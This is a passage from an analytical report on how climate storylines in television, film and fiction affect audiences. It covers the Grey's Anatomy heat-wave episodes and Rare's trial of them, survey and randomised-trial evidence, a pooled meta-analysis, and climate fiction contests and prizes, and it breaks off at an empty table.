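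The introduction may matter more for the working relationship that followed. TIME's profile *Meg Marinis* (2025) describes her working with NRDC and the electric vehicle maker Rivian. A continuing relationship with a showrunner is more useful to advocates than one storyline, because she decides what the writers do next.

### What the heat does in the story

The writers had a real disaster to draw on. In the summer of 2021, a "heat dome", a mass of hot air that stays in place for days, settled over the Pacific Northwest. Portland reached 116°F (47°C), and about 1,400 people died in the United States and Canada. Researchers found that global warming had made the heat wave worse.

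In the first episode, "Drop It Like It's Hot", the hospital's air conditioning fails, paramedics collapse and the emergency room runs out of ice. Pregnant women go into early labour. More patients arrive after a power cut at another hospital, until the staff have to turn people away. Two doctors, Jo and Lucas, go out to buy ice and walk into an armed robbery at a convenience store, where the robber is shot with his own gun. As surgeons operate on him, one makes a remark about gun laws, and an intern replies that violent crime rises with the temperature, which research supports.

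Much of the medical detail is realistic too. The show's doctors save heat stroke patients with ice baths, and the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Coping with extreme heat* describes emergency departments cooling people in body bags filled with ice water. Ben Warren, a surgical resident on the show, wants the hospital to have an emergency plan for heat. In ASPR TRACIE's *Extreme Heat Events*, a US government publication for health services, Seattle planners discuss their heat tip sheet and their review of the 2021 response.

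The heat leads to the ice run, the robbery and the surge of patients, so the story ranks well above a passing mention on Good Energy's scale. Yet the characters rarely mention climate change by name. Near the end of the second episode, Ben says the hospital isn't ready for heat domes or wildfires, and adds, "They're only increasing with climate change." The Los Angeles Times quotes no other line from the two episodes that names it.

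The season's opening is much blunter. Climate protesters block a bridge, and Jo, stuck in traffic, gets annoyed. Her partner, Link, scolds her, explaining that tick populations are exploding and the last ten years have been the hottest on record. This is close to the nagging that Good Energy's playbook warns against, although he criticises her impatience, not her carbon footprint. The heat wave storyline makes the same case better because the audience sees what heat does to patients without hearing a lecture.

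Heat also suits hospital dramas unusually well, because the genre needs a steady supply of emergencies and heat causes dramatic ones that doctors can treat within an episode. Sea-level rise would be much harder to use. *The Pitt*, another hospital drama, has a July heat wave in its second season, and Green4EMA's *The Pitt’s Cold Approach to a Warming Planet* suggests that the show's writers chose a subtle approach to the climate.

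About 2.28 million Americans watched "Drop It Like It's Hot" when it first aired, the same as the average for the season's seven earlier episodes. So the heat wave storyline didn't drive viewers away, although most of them could not have known how prominent it would be. *Grey's Anatomy (2024)*, a case study by BAFTA's environmental project, albert, goes further and treats the 3.9 billion minutes of the show that Americans streamed in April 2025 as proof that climate storylines don't detract from entertainment. But those viewers were choosing from more than 400 episodes, nearly all of them about subjects other than climate.

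Zoanne Clack, a producer and emergency physician, told the Hollywood Climate Summit that 20 million people see a story she tells on *Grey's Anatomy*, and that if a tenth of them get something out of it, "that's a lot of people". This episode's first-night broadcast audience was much smaller, at 2.28 million, and a tenth of that is 228,000. Streaming adds more viewers, but nobody has published a figure for this episode.

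### Rare's trial

Rare recruited about 3,600 people and showed some of them the first heat episode and others an unrelated episode. If participants were assigned at random, this comparison is much stronger evidence than a survey of fans. Anirudh Tiwathia, who directs Rare's behavioural science work on entertainment, told the Los Angeles Times before the study was finished that the heat episode had clearly left people more concerned and better informed.

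albert lists the later findings. People who saw the heat episode were readier to believe they would experience a heat wave that summer, and more concerned about how bad the damage could be. They knew more about how heat harms people and strains hospitals, worried more about their health, and felt more strongly that climate change could affect them. They were also more supportive of public cooling centres, where people can escape the heat, and of investment in hospital infrastructure.

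albert gives the direction of each change without its size, and in a trial this large the difference matters. Suppose Rare divided the sample equally between the heat episode, the heat episode plus an online video, and the unrelated episode. With 1,200 people in each group, a standardised effect of only 0.08 would be statistically significant, though it is less than half the size that usually counts as small. If half of the comparison group supported cooling centres, 54% support among those who saw the heat episode would be enough. "Increased support" could mean that or something far larger. albert also lists only changes that climate advocates would welcome, so its summary can't show whether Rare asked about other things and found no effect.

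The episodes show an overwhelmed emergency room and mention cooling centres several times. Cooling centres and better hospitals help people live with a hotter climate but do not cut emissions, and someone who doubts climate science could support both. Viewers who came to support these measures did not necessarily become more willing to pay a carbon tax.

Rare showed people the first episode, but Ben's line about climate change comes in the second, so something else must have increased viewers' sense that climate change could affect them personally. Perhaps other dialogue made the connection, or viewers made it themselves, or the survey question suggested it to people who had just watched an hour of television about heat stroke. Research on other kinds of material doesn't settle whether the words "climate change" are necessary. An experiment with 3,095 American adults, described by the USC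 Price School, found that using the phrase in television news reports on severe weather made a difference. But Thomas-Walters (2024) found that describing a heat wave without mentioning climate change was enough to shift beliefs.

Rare also planned to test whether the effects lasted several weeks. The closest thing to a public answer is a claim in the Television Academy's notice for an April 2026 event, *From Script to Significance* (2026), that the episode "helped audiences remember life-saving actions long after watching". The notice doesn't define "long after" or give any figures, and the event's speakers came from Rare, NRDC and Green Screen. Remembering what to do in a heat wave is valuable, perhaps more so than staying worried about one, but it doesn't show that the worry or the support for cooling centres lasted. It is plausible that some of the effects did, since Tiwathia, Thulin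 and colleagues found in *Small Screen, Big Impact* that many of the shifts caused by a *Madam Secretary* episode remained after two weeks.

Rare has a stake in finding that climate stories influence audiences. In *How Minds Change On-Screen and at Home*, an advice piece for Good Energy, Tiwathia and Watamanuk assure screenwriters that their stories can change hearts and minds. Ellis Watamanuk heads Rare's entertainment work and has run campaigns for films. In May 2025 the Arthur Vining Davis Foundations (AVDF) approved a $362,587 grant for Rare both to study climate messages and to influence the media that carry them. Rare's stake doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to want the full list of questions and answers before relying on the findings.

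### Companion videos

Some of the people in Rare's trial watched the heat episode and then a companion video, a short online clip that states a story's theme outright. Action for the Climate Emergency, a campaign group, had paid social media creators to make 21 videos linked to the show, and Rare used four of these videos. A gardener with 234,000 Instagram followers made one, and an artist with an audience of two million made another. The clips restated the health dangers of extreme heat.

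Tiwathia calls phones and laptops the "second screen", and thinks a video there can "pick up the baton" from the main story. It is unclear whether the videos did this for *Grey's Anatomy*, because the findings albert lists concern only the episode. Action for the Climate Emergency's own survey found that social media users who saw the videos understood the links between heat, health and global warming better than typical *Grey's Anatomy* viewers did. This is very weak evidence that the videos had an effect, because people who follow a gardener online and watch a video about heat may well have known more to begin with.

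An experiment that Rare published in 2024 on *Don't Look Up*, the comet satire, also supports the idea. The Los Angeles Times reported that people who watched the film were "far more likely" to support climate action if they also watched a climate video starring its lead actor, Leonardo DiCaprio. The newspaper gives no percentages. It also compares the film and video together only with the film alone, which doesn't show whether the film contributed anything, as the invented figures below illustrate.

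| Invented share supporting climate action | Neither | Film only | Video only | Film and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video does all the work | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The film makes the video more persuasive | 50% | 50% | 53% | 60% |

In both rows, adding the video to the film raises support from 50% to 60%. In the first row, advocates could circulate the video without involving Hollywood. Researchers could distinguish the two cases only by including a group that saw the video without the film.

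An explanation can also easily add to *Don't Look Up*, because its climate message is an allegory that some viewers will miss. Green Matters' *Leo DiCaprio’s Advice for ‘Don’t Look Up’ Viewers* reports that DiCaprio, in an Instagram video about the film, called it an analogy for "our inability to hear and listen to scientific truth". Viewers can understand a heat wave in a hospital without an explanation, so a companion video probably adds less to *Grey's Anatomy*.

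There are still good reasons to put the message in a separate video. A doctor who stops treating a patient to explain greenhouse gases is out of character, and the audience will notice. Riches (2025) argues that direct warnings make people shut down. If so, a speech mid-episode could break the absorption that is supposed to make the story persuasive. But a companion video is also a direct warning, so this argument works only if the story leaves people more receptive afterwards (the second row of the table).

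A more practical reason is that advocates can't dictate dialogue to ABC, but they can commission a video that names climate change, lists the signs of heat stroke and tells people where to go. They can also choose the speaker. Tiwathia and Watamanuk advise that people are much more likely to adopt a behaviour from someone they identify with, and a gardener's followers may listen to her about heat when they would ignore an environmental group. Miguel Sabido likewise had well-known actors deliver his epilogues.

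*Grey's Anatomy* had done this before. After an episode about sexual assault, its star, Ellen Pompeo, appeared in an announcement giving the number of a national hotline. Online searches for the hotline rose by 41%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How a 'Grey's Anatomy' episode boosted sexual assault awareness*. Nobody can separate the effects of the episode and the announcement because they aired together, but viewers at least got the number when they were most likely to want it.

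The same show also provides the best counterexample. In 2008 the health research organisation KFF worked with the writers to put a health message into the script, and KFF's *Television as a Health Educator* (2008) describes telephone surveys of regular viewers one week before the episode, one week after and six weeks after. Awareness of the message quadrupled, according to Hollywood, Health & Society's *Unique Experiment Finds Health Content Placed in ‘Grey’s Anatomy’ Episode Quadrupled Awareness*. A medical fact does not sound like a campaign when a television doctor tells it to a patient, because doctors normally say such things. The case for a separate video is stronger when no character has a natural reason to say the words.

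Outside a trial, very few people will see both the episode and the video. The episode's first broadcast reached fewer than one American adult in a hundred. If 200,000 American adults watched the artist's clip and were as likely as anyone else to have seen that broadcast, fewer than 2,000 of them would have seen both. Streaming would raise the number, and fans of the show may be more likely to come across the videos, but the overlap would still be small. Running the clip straight after the episode, as ABC did with Pompeo's announcement, would solve this but would require the network's consent.

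### What other shows could copy

Advocates can reproduce some of these conditions by finding a broker whom writers trust and bringing writers a well-documented disaster. It is much harder to make a writer want a climate story, or to find a climate harm that fits a legal drama or a sitcom as neatly as heat fits a hospital drama. It makes sense to start with shows whose writers are already interested and whose weekly plots can use the subject, which is roughly what Umhoefer did.

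Networks can also be an obstacle. According to the Los Angeles Times, ABC's owner, Disney, is among the companies that President Trump has sued or threatened to sue. That may make executives warier of climate plots. Marinis's team said it had no plans to back down.

How often the approach works is unknown. Reporters covered the introduction that led to two episodes and a trial, and had no reason to cover any that failed. If Green Screen published how many introductions it makes in a year and how many of the resulting stories reach the screen, other advocates could judge whether the *Grey's Anatomy* result was typical or lucky.

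## What climate films and television do to viewers' beliefs and behaviour

Rare's trial of the *Grey's Anatomy* heat episode is one of only a few randomised trials of climate drama. Many claims about the influence of climate films rest on surveys comparing people who saw a film with people who didn't. The trials suggest that a climate story changes what viewers say they believe, usually by a modest amount, and that viewers remember facts from the story for longer than their opinions stay changed. There is much less evidence on whether viewers act on what they saw.

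### Surveys of people who chose to watch

According to the abstract of *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, surveyed Americans a week before the film *The Day After Tomorrow* opened in May 2004 and again four weeks later. He added extra people who had seen the film to the second survey. His essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of those who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't.

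Self-selection could explain the 11-point gap, since people who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences and still found viewers more worried and more supportive of climate policy. But two people of the same age and party can differ in how much they care about the climate. If concerned people were only 1.8 times as likely as others to see the film, the gap would appear even if the film changed nobody's mind.

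Self-selection explains another of his findings less well. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on a new ice age, the two premises of the plot. Caring about the climate gives people no obvious reason to expect an ice age, so many viewers probably got the idea from the film. This is fairly good evidence that people learn from blockbusters, but some of what they learned from this one was wrong. As Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* points out, the film's sudden freeze only slightly resembles real warming. In Germany, filmgoers thought climate change was less likely after seeing the film than before, although they were more willing to act on it.

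Leiserowitz's figures suggest a smaller effect than his conclusion that a fictional film can have social impact "at scale. Period." About a tenth of Americans saw the film, so if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised concern nationwide by 1.1 points. That would be more than two million adults, a good result for any campaign, but too small a change for an ordinary national poll to detect.

He attributes the film's power to its images and to transportation, but the results he cites don't include a measure of how absorbed viewers were. Merry and Payne (2025) measured this in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, using a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022, a few months after the comet satire appeared on Netflix. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply engaged by the film held stronger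 pro-environmental attitudes.

Merry and Payne take this as a sign that absorption can shape opinion, but viewers' existing opinions could equally shape how absorbed they become. A person who already thinks that politicians ignore climate scientists will probably enjoy a satire about it, while a person who thinks the opposite will find it irritating. Asking people months later how absorbed they were can't separate these two explanations.

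The film looks much less helpful in a rival survey, *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, by Marshall and Lu of Potential Energy, a climate communications group. They report that support for immediate government action rose by 1% among Democrats who watched and 9% among independents, but fell by 15% among Republicans. Only a fraction of the more than 2,700 responses can have come from Republicans who had watched the film, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Its direction is harder to dismiss, because Republicans who choose to watch a climate film should already be more supportive of climate action than other Republicans.

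The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because Merry and Payne's result compares absorbed viewers with less absorbed ones. A few Republicans could have loved the film while a larger number found it smug and hardened their views. If so, the film may have had opposite effects on people in the same party, and advocates who quote only the survey they like will misjudge its effect.

### Trials that assign viewers by chance

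A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when viewers choose what to watch. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes one that involved 1,014 people and used an episode of *Madam Secretary*. According to Tiwathia and colleagues, the episode shows a "super typhoon" threatening the island nation of Nauru, and the US secretary of state must work out how to relocate its entire population permanently. The researchers questioned people before they watched, immediately afterwards, three to five days later, and seven to ten days later.

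People who saw the episode became significantly more likely to hold pro-climate beliefs and attitudes. These changes tended to shrink over time but were often still present at the last survey, which came slightly earlier than the two weeks mentioned in Tiwathia and colleagues' summary for Rare. They describe the rise in concern as "substantial" but give no figure for it there.

*Changing minds about climate change in Indonesia through a TV drama* (2024), by Green, Eko and colleagues, reports the most informative of the climate trials, because it used a two-hour version of a story that originally ran for several hours and followed up with participants five months later. The series, *#CeritaKita* ("Our Story"), came from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity. Its hero, Bodo, is a transitional character in Miguel Sabido's sense. He begins with no interest in the climate, sees floods,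 rubbish and felled forests, learns what causes them from Tuji, the woman he loves, and wins a local election on a promise of sustainable development.

The researchers recruited 869 young adults in five cities who regularly watched the channel but had not seen the series. Each received links to four half-hour programmes to watch at home over a week. Half got a condensed version of *#CeritaKita* with its companion discussion show, and the others got an unrelated drama and discussion of similar quality. The first survey took place within a week of viewing. The table shows its main results as standardised effects, calculated from the researchers' published averages and margins of error.

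| Outcome within a week | Difference between the groups | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that eating more beef leads to water shortages | 54% against 28% | 0.58 |
| Knew that food waste produces methane | 51% against 34% | 0.35 |
| Knew two causes of recent floods | 42% against 30% | 0.27 |
| Wanted more media coverage of climate and deforestation | 0.16 on a four-point scale | 0.21 |
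| Felt motivated to discuss climate change in public | 0.12 on a three-point scale | 0.21 |
| Supported the government's pledge to stop deforestation | 0.11 on a four-point scale | 0.14 |
| Had talked about climate with family or friends | 79% against 73% | 0.13 |
| Would join a local tree planting or river clean-up | 2 percentage points | 0.07 (could be chance) |

The effects get smaller down the table, from facts to opinions to action. The series taught viewers a good deal and made them somewhat more interested in hearing more, but it hardly affected whether they would turn out to plant a tree. It also failed to persuade them that people in cities could do anything about deforestation, even though the plot was partly about that.

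There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The published percentages for the three possible answers to the beef question add up to 162% among those who saw the series, so either people could choose more than one answer or the table contains a mistake. A more serious problem is that interest in following an influencer who campaigns on education also rose, by about 0.18, which is more than support for the pledge did. The researchers had expected less change for this influencer than for one who campaigns on the environment. They suggest the rise may be a false positive, which can happen when a survey has many questions. If so, one or two of the smaller climate effects could be false positives as well.

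Five months later, 626 people answered a second survey. Those who had seen the series still knew more about why the floods happened, though the gap had narrowed. Nearly all the other effects had disappeared, including the extra support for the pledge and the greater willingness to share posts about the environment. Green and colleagues suggest that continuing or seasonal programmes are needed to sustain these effects.

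Both of these trials used stories that are openly about the climate. Good Energy and its allies mostly ask for much less, so a test of a small moment is more relevant to them. Researchers have run one using a restaurant scene from *And Just Like That*, the sequel to *Sex and the City*. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, mentions Miranda's plant-based burger when it argues for embedding climate messages in popular entertainment. In the experiment, one group saw a plant-based order, another saw a switch from steak to a plant-based dish, and the comparison group saw a steak order.

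Viewers who saw either of the two plant-based versions thought it more normal to order such food (by 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.22) and thought more people were already cutting down on meat (by 0.25, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.36). These differences seem to be points on each question's own answer scale, not standardised effects. The odds of these viewers calling meat reduction the right thing to do were 1.22 times as high, which would raise agreement from, say, 50% to 55%. People liked the clip just as much whichever dish they saw, which should reassure writers who worry that a climate detail will spoil a scene.

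But viewers of the plant-based versions were no more confident that they could eat less meat, and no more interested in being sent recipes. The rise in their intention to cut down over the next year could easily be chance. Tiwathia and Watamanuk tell screenwriters that the best predictor of climate action is believing that other people are already acting. The scene shifted that belief without clearly raising intentions. Perhaps one meal is too little, or perhaps people who eat less meat notice others doing the same, in which case the belief predicts action without causing it.

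*The impact of climate content* (Graves, Swords and Morris, 2024), a study for BAFTA's environmental project and the University of York, divided 640 people between programmes that had climate as a main theme and programmes that mentioned it in passing. Concern rose significantly in both groups, and the behavioural responses were similar, though the main-theme programmes affected a slightly wider range of green behaviours. This is the most encouraging result for the brief-mention strategy. However, the study had no third group watching something unrelated, so the rise in both groups could partly reflect people's awareness that they were taking part in a climate study.

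### What viewers do afterwards

Leiserowitz found that people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow* were more likely to say that their next car would be fuel-efficient. Few studies measure what people did rather than what they said they would do.

Web traffic is one such record. Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, collected visitor figures for six websites about global warming around the film's release. Traffic rose from ten days before the film opened until 19 days after. Two research institutes launched their pages only for the opening and so missed the first week of extra interest, which campaigners could avoid by preparing earlier. Hardly anyone had seen the film during the ten days before it opened, so trailers and news coverage must have caused that part of the rise. A long argument in the press about a film's accuracy may help a cause as much as the film does.

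The best study of behaviour concerns a documentary rather than a drama. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) asked whether *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film of Al Gore's climate lecture, led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that cut emissions, meant to cancel out the buyer's own. A year's worth cost about $100. He used the sales records of one seller, Carbonfund, and a list of the 1,389 American postal areas with a cinema that showed the film. He compared sales in areas within ten miles of such a cinema with sales in areas further away, before, during and after the film's run.

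The comparison works because sales in the two kinds of area rose and fell together both before the film opened and after it left cinemas. In June and July 2006, when the film earned most of its revenue, sales in the nearby areas rose by 50% relative to the rest. Something other than the film could explain this only if it raised sales near those cinemas in exactly those two months. Distributors did favour liberal areas, but the effect was larger in conservative ones, though that difference could be chance.

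The 50% increase amounted to 182 extra offsets worth $16,150. Jacobsen roughly estimated the effect across all offset sellers in the country at 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, about what 5,500 American households produce in a year. The effect had vanished by October. The offsets lasted a year, and people who bought them because of the film don't seem to have bought them again the following summer. Carbonfund didn't remind buyers that their offsets had run out, so some may have forgotten rather than lost interest.

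Offset purchases are in some ways an easy place to find an effect, as Jacobsen recognised when he chose to study them. Hardly anybody buys an offset except out of concern for the climate, so a change in concern shows up clearly. He judged that any effect on electricity use would be too small to detect, because few people in a given area had seen the film and many other things affect their bills. The lack of evidence on behaviour is partly due to the difficulty of detecting such small effects, and doesn't prove that films leave behaviour unchanged.

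McCormick, Aldous and Yarbrough (2024), in *Joy*, followed viewers for four weeks. They randomly assigned people recruited online to watch a clip from *The Crown* about London's deadly smog, from a documentary about a Kenyan farmer, or from *Promised Land*, a drama about fracking. Viewers rated the emotions they had felt. Later they reported which of 12 actions they had taken in the past two weeks, such as talking to a friend about environmental threats or contacting an official. Viewers who had felt more joy reported more actions. Those who had felt more fear also reported more, but the link was weaker.

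McCormick and colleagues suggest that joyful stories may be the most effective at increasing climate action, but their study can't establish this. They randomly assigned the clips, not the emotions viewers felt, and cheerful, energetic people may both enjoy a clip more and do more afterwards. Everyone saw an environmental clip, so the study can't show whether watching one increased action at all. The "before" survey asked about the past six months and the later ones about two weeks, so their counts of actions can't be compared directly. Only 352 of the 756 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out had been more active than those who stayed. Among these viewers, fear was associated with slightly more action, although advocates often say that frightening stories paralyse people.

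*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* describes an experiment in which 1,085 British adults received either a climate story, as text, audio or video, or a control story. The researchers recorded real donations as well as opinions, and found that the video version could increase giving. A donation is a better measure of behaviour than a stated intention, but donating when a researcher has just offered the chance is much easier than changing a diet.

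The gap between intention and action has shown up most plainly in diet. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* reports three randomised trials of a 20-minute film about the harm that eating meat does to health, animals and the environment. The film produced very large changes in how much meat people intended to eat, but no change in how much they ate. For the third trial, the researchers added a pledge, goal-setting exercises and a reminder email, and recruited people who were interested in nutrition research. According to Rethink Priorities, the research group that published the trials, the film still didn't reduce how much meat people ate. A good drama might do better than this informational film, but the result gives reason to doubt studies that use stated intentions as a stand-in for behaviour.

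### The average of 77 experiments

Single trials are noisy, and researchers are more likely to publish the ones that find an effect. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on stories told through film, television or radio, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of the experiments, the comparison group got an unrelated programme or nothing. The other 14 compared a story with a non-narrative message that gave the same information.

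The average effect on attitudes was 0.28. If 100 people haven't seen a story about some danger, 50 of them are more worried than the group's midpoint. Among 100 similar people who have seen it, about 61 would be above that same point, so the story moves about 11 people in 100 across it. The last column of the table gives this number for each result, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

| Pooled result | Standardised effect | 95% interval | Viewers above the comparison group's midpoint, per 100 |
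|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 61 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 | 62 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 62 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 | 58 |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 | 52 |
| All outcomes, laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 | 63 |
| All outcomes, online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 | 61 |
| All outcomes, field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 | 54 |
| Story against non-story message | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59 |

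This is a respectable effect for an hour or two of entertainment. Rahmani and colleagues also checked for the usual sign of publication bias, larger effects in small studies than in large ones, and found none. The result for behaviour is less certain than the one for attitudes because its interval nearly reaches zero.

How far these findings apply to climate stories is less clear. The researchers searched for work published from 2009 to 2020, before any of the climate trials described here came out. About a third of the experiments dealt with prejudice and another third with health. Stories seemed to work somewhat better against prejudice than on other topics, perhaps because getting to know a character reduces dislike of the character's group. Climate change isn't a group of people viewers could come to like in this way. The Indonesian effects on opinion, about 0.14 to 0.21, are slightly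 below the pooled figure for attitudes.

The scene in the *And Just Like That* experiment changed perceived norms but not intentions. The pooled experiments showed the reverse on average, with a change in intentions and barely any in norms. Only eight of them measured norms, so that average is imprecise. Still, the theory that a show changes behaviour by making it look normal has less support than its popularity among climate advocates suggests.

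Only four experiments tested whether a story made people give an issue higher priority, and the estimated effect, 0.16, could be due to chance. More evidence would be useful because many people already agree that climate change is a problem but rank it below almost everything else. Leiserowitz found a similar pattern in 2004, when far more Americans said they were concerned about global warming than said they actively worried about it.

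Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of stories and plain messages, but this doesn't prove that stories have no advantage. The best estimate favours stories by 0.23, nearly as much as the whole effect of watching one. But it comes from so few experiments that the true figure could be zero or twice as large. The evidence doesn't yet establish that stories overcome people's resistance in a way that facts can't.

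The researchers suggest that stories may matter mainly because people are willing to watch them. In several of the experiments, participants enjoyed the story more than the equivalent information. This would be reason enough for climate advocates to use stories, since a drama with ten million viewers does more than an equally persuasive lecture with ten thousand. But none of the experiments that compared stories with information let people choose whether to watch, so this advantage is also untested. Programmes made purely to entertain had about the same average effect (0.24) as programmes designed to teach (0.23), which is encouraging for anyone who works with Hollywood.

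### Why trials can be wrong in both directions

In most of these experiments, the researchers choose what people watch, and the participants have agreed to watch it. At home, they could look at their phones or watch something else. This probably explains much of the gap between the average effects of 0.32 in the laboratory and 0.11 in the field. Comparing these averages is not conclusive, because laboratory and field experiments also differ in their topics and participants. However, Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which the same story had a stronger effect in laboratory-like conditions than in the field.

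Forced viewing also exposes people to a story they would never have chosen. Suppose a climate drama persuades one in ten undecided viewers and nobody else. If 40 of every 100 trial participants are undecided, it changes four minds. If most people who choose to watch it at home already agree, and only ten in every 100 are undecided, it changes one. The trial result is correct for its participants but overstates the broadcast's effect per viewer by a factor of four. This is a good argument for putting climate into shows that people watch for other reasons, because those viewers haven't selected themselves by their opinions on climate.

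Participants can also usually guess what a study is about. Someone who is asked about the climate right after watching an hour of television about an island disappearing under the sea knows which answers the researchers would like. Delayed surveys and real purchases are less open to this problem, and they tend to show smaller or shorter effects. In nearly all the experiments that questioned the same people twice, the effect shrank, as it did in Indonesia. On average, experiments that measured people later found effects almost as large as those that measured them immediately (0.20 against 0.27), but these were different experiments on different stories, so the similar averages don't show that effects last.

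Other features of the trials push the estimates down. Most test one episode on people who may not know the characters. A regular viewer has known them for years, will see them again next week, and may talk about the episode at work. Some of the Indonesians assigned to watch *#CeritaKita* didn't, or paid little attention. Only 38% could answer all four questions about the plot, so the effect on those who did watch was probably larger than the published one. A trial of a single episode also can't measure how decades of small families on Brazilian television may have changed the number of children viewers wanted.

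Whether the effects of many small exposures add up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose a show mentions the climate once a month, each mention has an effect of 0.10, and half of the accumulated effect fades before the next mention. The total climbs towards 0.20 and levels off. If only a fifth fades each month, the total climbs towards 0.50, which is more than almost any single film achieves. If nine tenths fades, repetition adds almost nothing. The Indonesian survey at five months suggests that effects on opinion fade too quickly for a large build-up to be likely, but the researchers measured opinions only twice, and nobody in the trial saw a second season.

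## Climate fiction contests, prizes and their readers

Short stories cost so little that advocates can pay for them directly, without waiting for a studio. Two American contests have done this, one since 2016 and the other since 2021. A British prize has rewarded published climate novels since 2025. Research suggests that reading a climate story makes people somewhat more worried about climate change for a short time, and that most people who pick up a climate novel were probably worried already.

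### Two contests and a prize

Arizona State University ran its Everything Change contest in 2016, 2018 and 2020. Gizmodo's *Write a Short Story About Climate Change, And Win $1000!* announced the first, which the science fiction novelist Kim Stanley Robinson judged. Arizona State University's *Everything Change contest challenges authors from around the globe* (2020) asked for stories of up to 5,000 words in which people live within the planet's limits, and which emphasise organisations and societies more than individuals. The winner received $1,000 and nine finalists received $100 each. Arizona State University's *Climate fiction contest* reports more than 580 entries from 77 countries and a free digital anthology published on Earth Day 2021.

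The online magazine Grist started its own contest, Imagine 2200, in 2021. Locus' *Imagine 2200 Short Story Winners* (2021) gives the theme as "climate fiction for future ancestors". Stories must be set within roughly the next 180 years, in a future where climate solutions have flourished. Grist's *Imagine 2200* drew 1,000 submissions for its 2024 collection, and reviewers and judges picked three winners and nine finalists.

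The Climate Fiction Prize gives £10,000 a year to one novel published in the UK that engages with the climate crisis. Climate Spring, an organisation that promotes climate storytelling, backs the prize. Abi Daré won the first prize in May 2025 with *And So I Roar* (Climate Spring, *And So I Roar by Abi Dare wins first-ever Climate Fiction Prize*, 2025). For the second prize, the judges cut a longlist of 12 novels to a shortlist of six and chose *Hum* by Helen Phillips. Entries for 2027 are open, according to the prize's website.

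The 2026 Climate Fiction Prize went to a novel that is also about AI, Helen Phillips's *Hum*, which is set in a hot near future full of intelligent robots. Climate Spring's *Hum by Helen Phillips wins 2026 Climate Fiction Prize* (2026) explains that the heroine, May, loses her job to artificial intelligence. She then earns money by letting experimenters alter her face so that surveillance systems can't recognise it, and spends much of it on a visit to one of the last green spaces. In this summary, the technology takes away people's jobs and privacy but causes nothing close to an AI catastrophe.

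### Paying for new stories or rewarding finished ones

A contest with a brief gets people to write, which is the first step in the chain of influence. Arizona State's 2020 prizes totaled $1,900, or about $3 per story submitted. That figure excludes the cost of staff and judges, and some entrants may have submitted stories they had already written. Still, the NRDC fellowship for screenwriters pays each writer more than ten times that prize total. A brief also gives advocates a say in the content. Grist, for example, can use its brief to ask for hopeful stories.

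In return, the organisers get short work, often by little-known writers, and have to find readers for it themselves. They also reject nearly every entry. Arizona State published 10 of 580 and Grist 12 of 1,000. The hundreds of rejected entrants may write more climate stories, which could matter more than the anthology, but only a survey of past entrants would show whether they keep writing them.

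A prize for published novels can bring more readers to a book that a publisher has already edited, printed and promoted, but it comes too late to shape the book itself. It might encourage other novelists to write about the climate, though one award of £10,000 is a poor reason to spend years on a novel, and novelists don't seem to need the encouragement. An essay in Prospect on the state of the genre names four climate novels due out in the summer of 2026 alone. A contest works at a much earlier stage than a prize, and the two could sensibly be used together.

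### Readership, careers and adaptations

The number of entries doesn't measure how many people read the resulting stories. For 12 online stories to reach as many people in total as the first broadcast of the *Grey's Anatomy* heat episode, each would need 190,000 readers.

Publishers keep sales figures private, so outsiders would struggle to measure how a prize affects a novel's sales. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) used ratings on the book website Goodreads as a very rough substitute, listing them for 19 of the best-known climate novels and similar works. Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* had 65,765 ratings, and it and Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* together accounted for about two thirds of the total. More than half of the works had fewer than 2,200 ratings, and one had a single rating. A prize could greatly help a book near the bottom of that list,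 but the 2026 prize went to Phillips, who already had an established reputation as a National Book Award nominee.

Contests also attract writers who are already working. Rich Larson came third in Grist's 2021 contest, and Locus' *2025 Imagine 2200 Contest Winners* (2025) lists him among that year's finalists. A winner's later success may show that the judges recognised talent, rather than that the contest helped. A fairer test would compare the writers who just made Grist's final 12 with those who just missed it. For the prize, researchers could compare the winner's sales with those of the other five shortlisted novels, before and after the ceremony.

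Short fiction in *The New Yorker* shows little sign of a wider change. Rice University's *Study finds climate change missing from stories shaping modern culture* reports that climate change appeared in 10.1% of 474 original stories the magazine published from 2014 to 2023, with no rise over the decade, although the Colby study found a rise in popular films. However, 10.1% is only about 48 stories, so chance could have hidden a modest increase. Two small contests were also unlikely to change what the magazine prints.

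Prose fiction can lead to films, but often slowly. The 2016 film *Arrival* was based on a short story that Ted Chiang had published 18 years earlier.

### Who picks up a climate novel

In September 2016, Schneider-Mayerson, who later helped create the Climate Reality Check, surveyed 161 American readers of the 19 works. He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Respondents had to describe the plot in their own words, and he threw out answers copied from the internet. He also asked a random sample of 205 other Mechanical Turk users the same questions about age, politics and concern about climate change.

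| | Climate fiction readers | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
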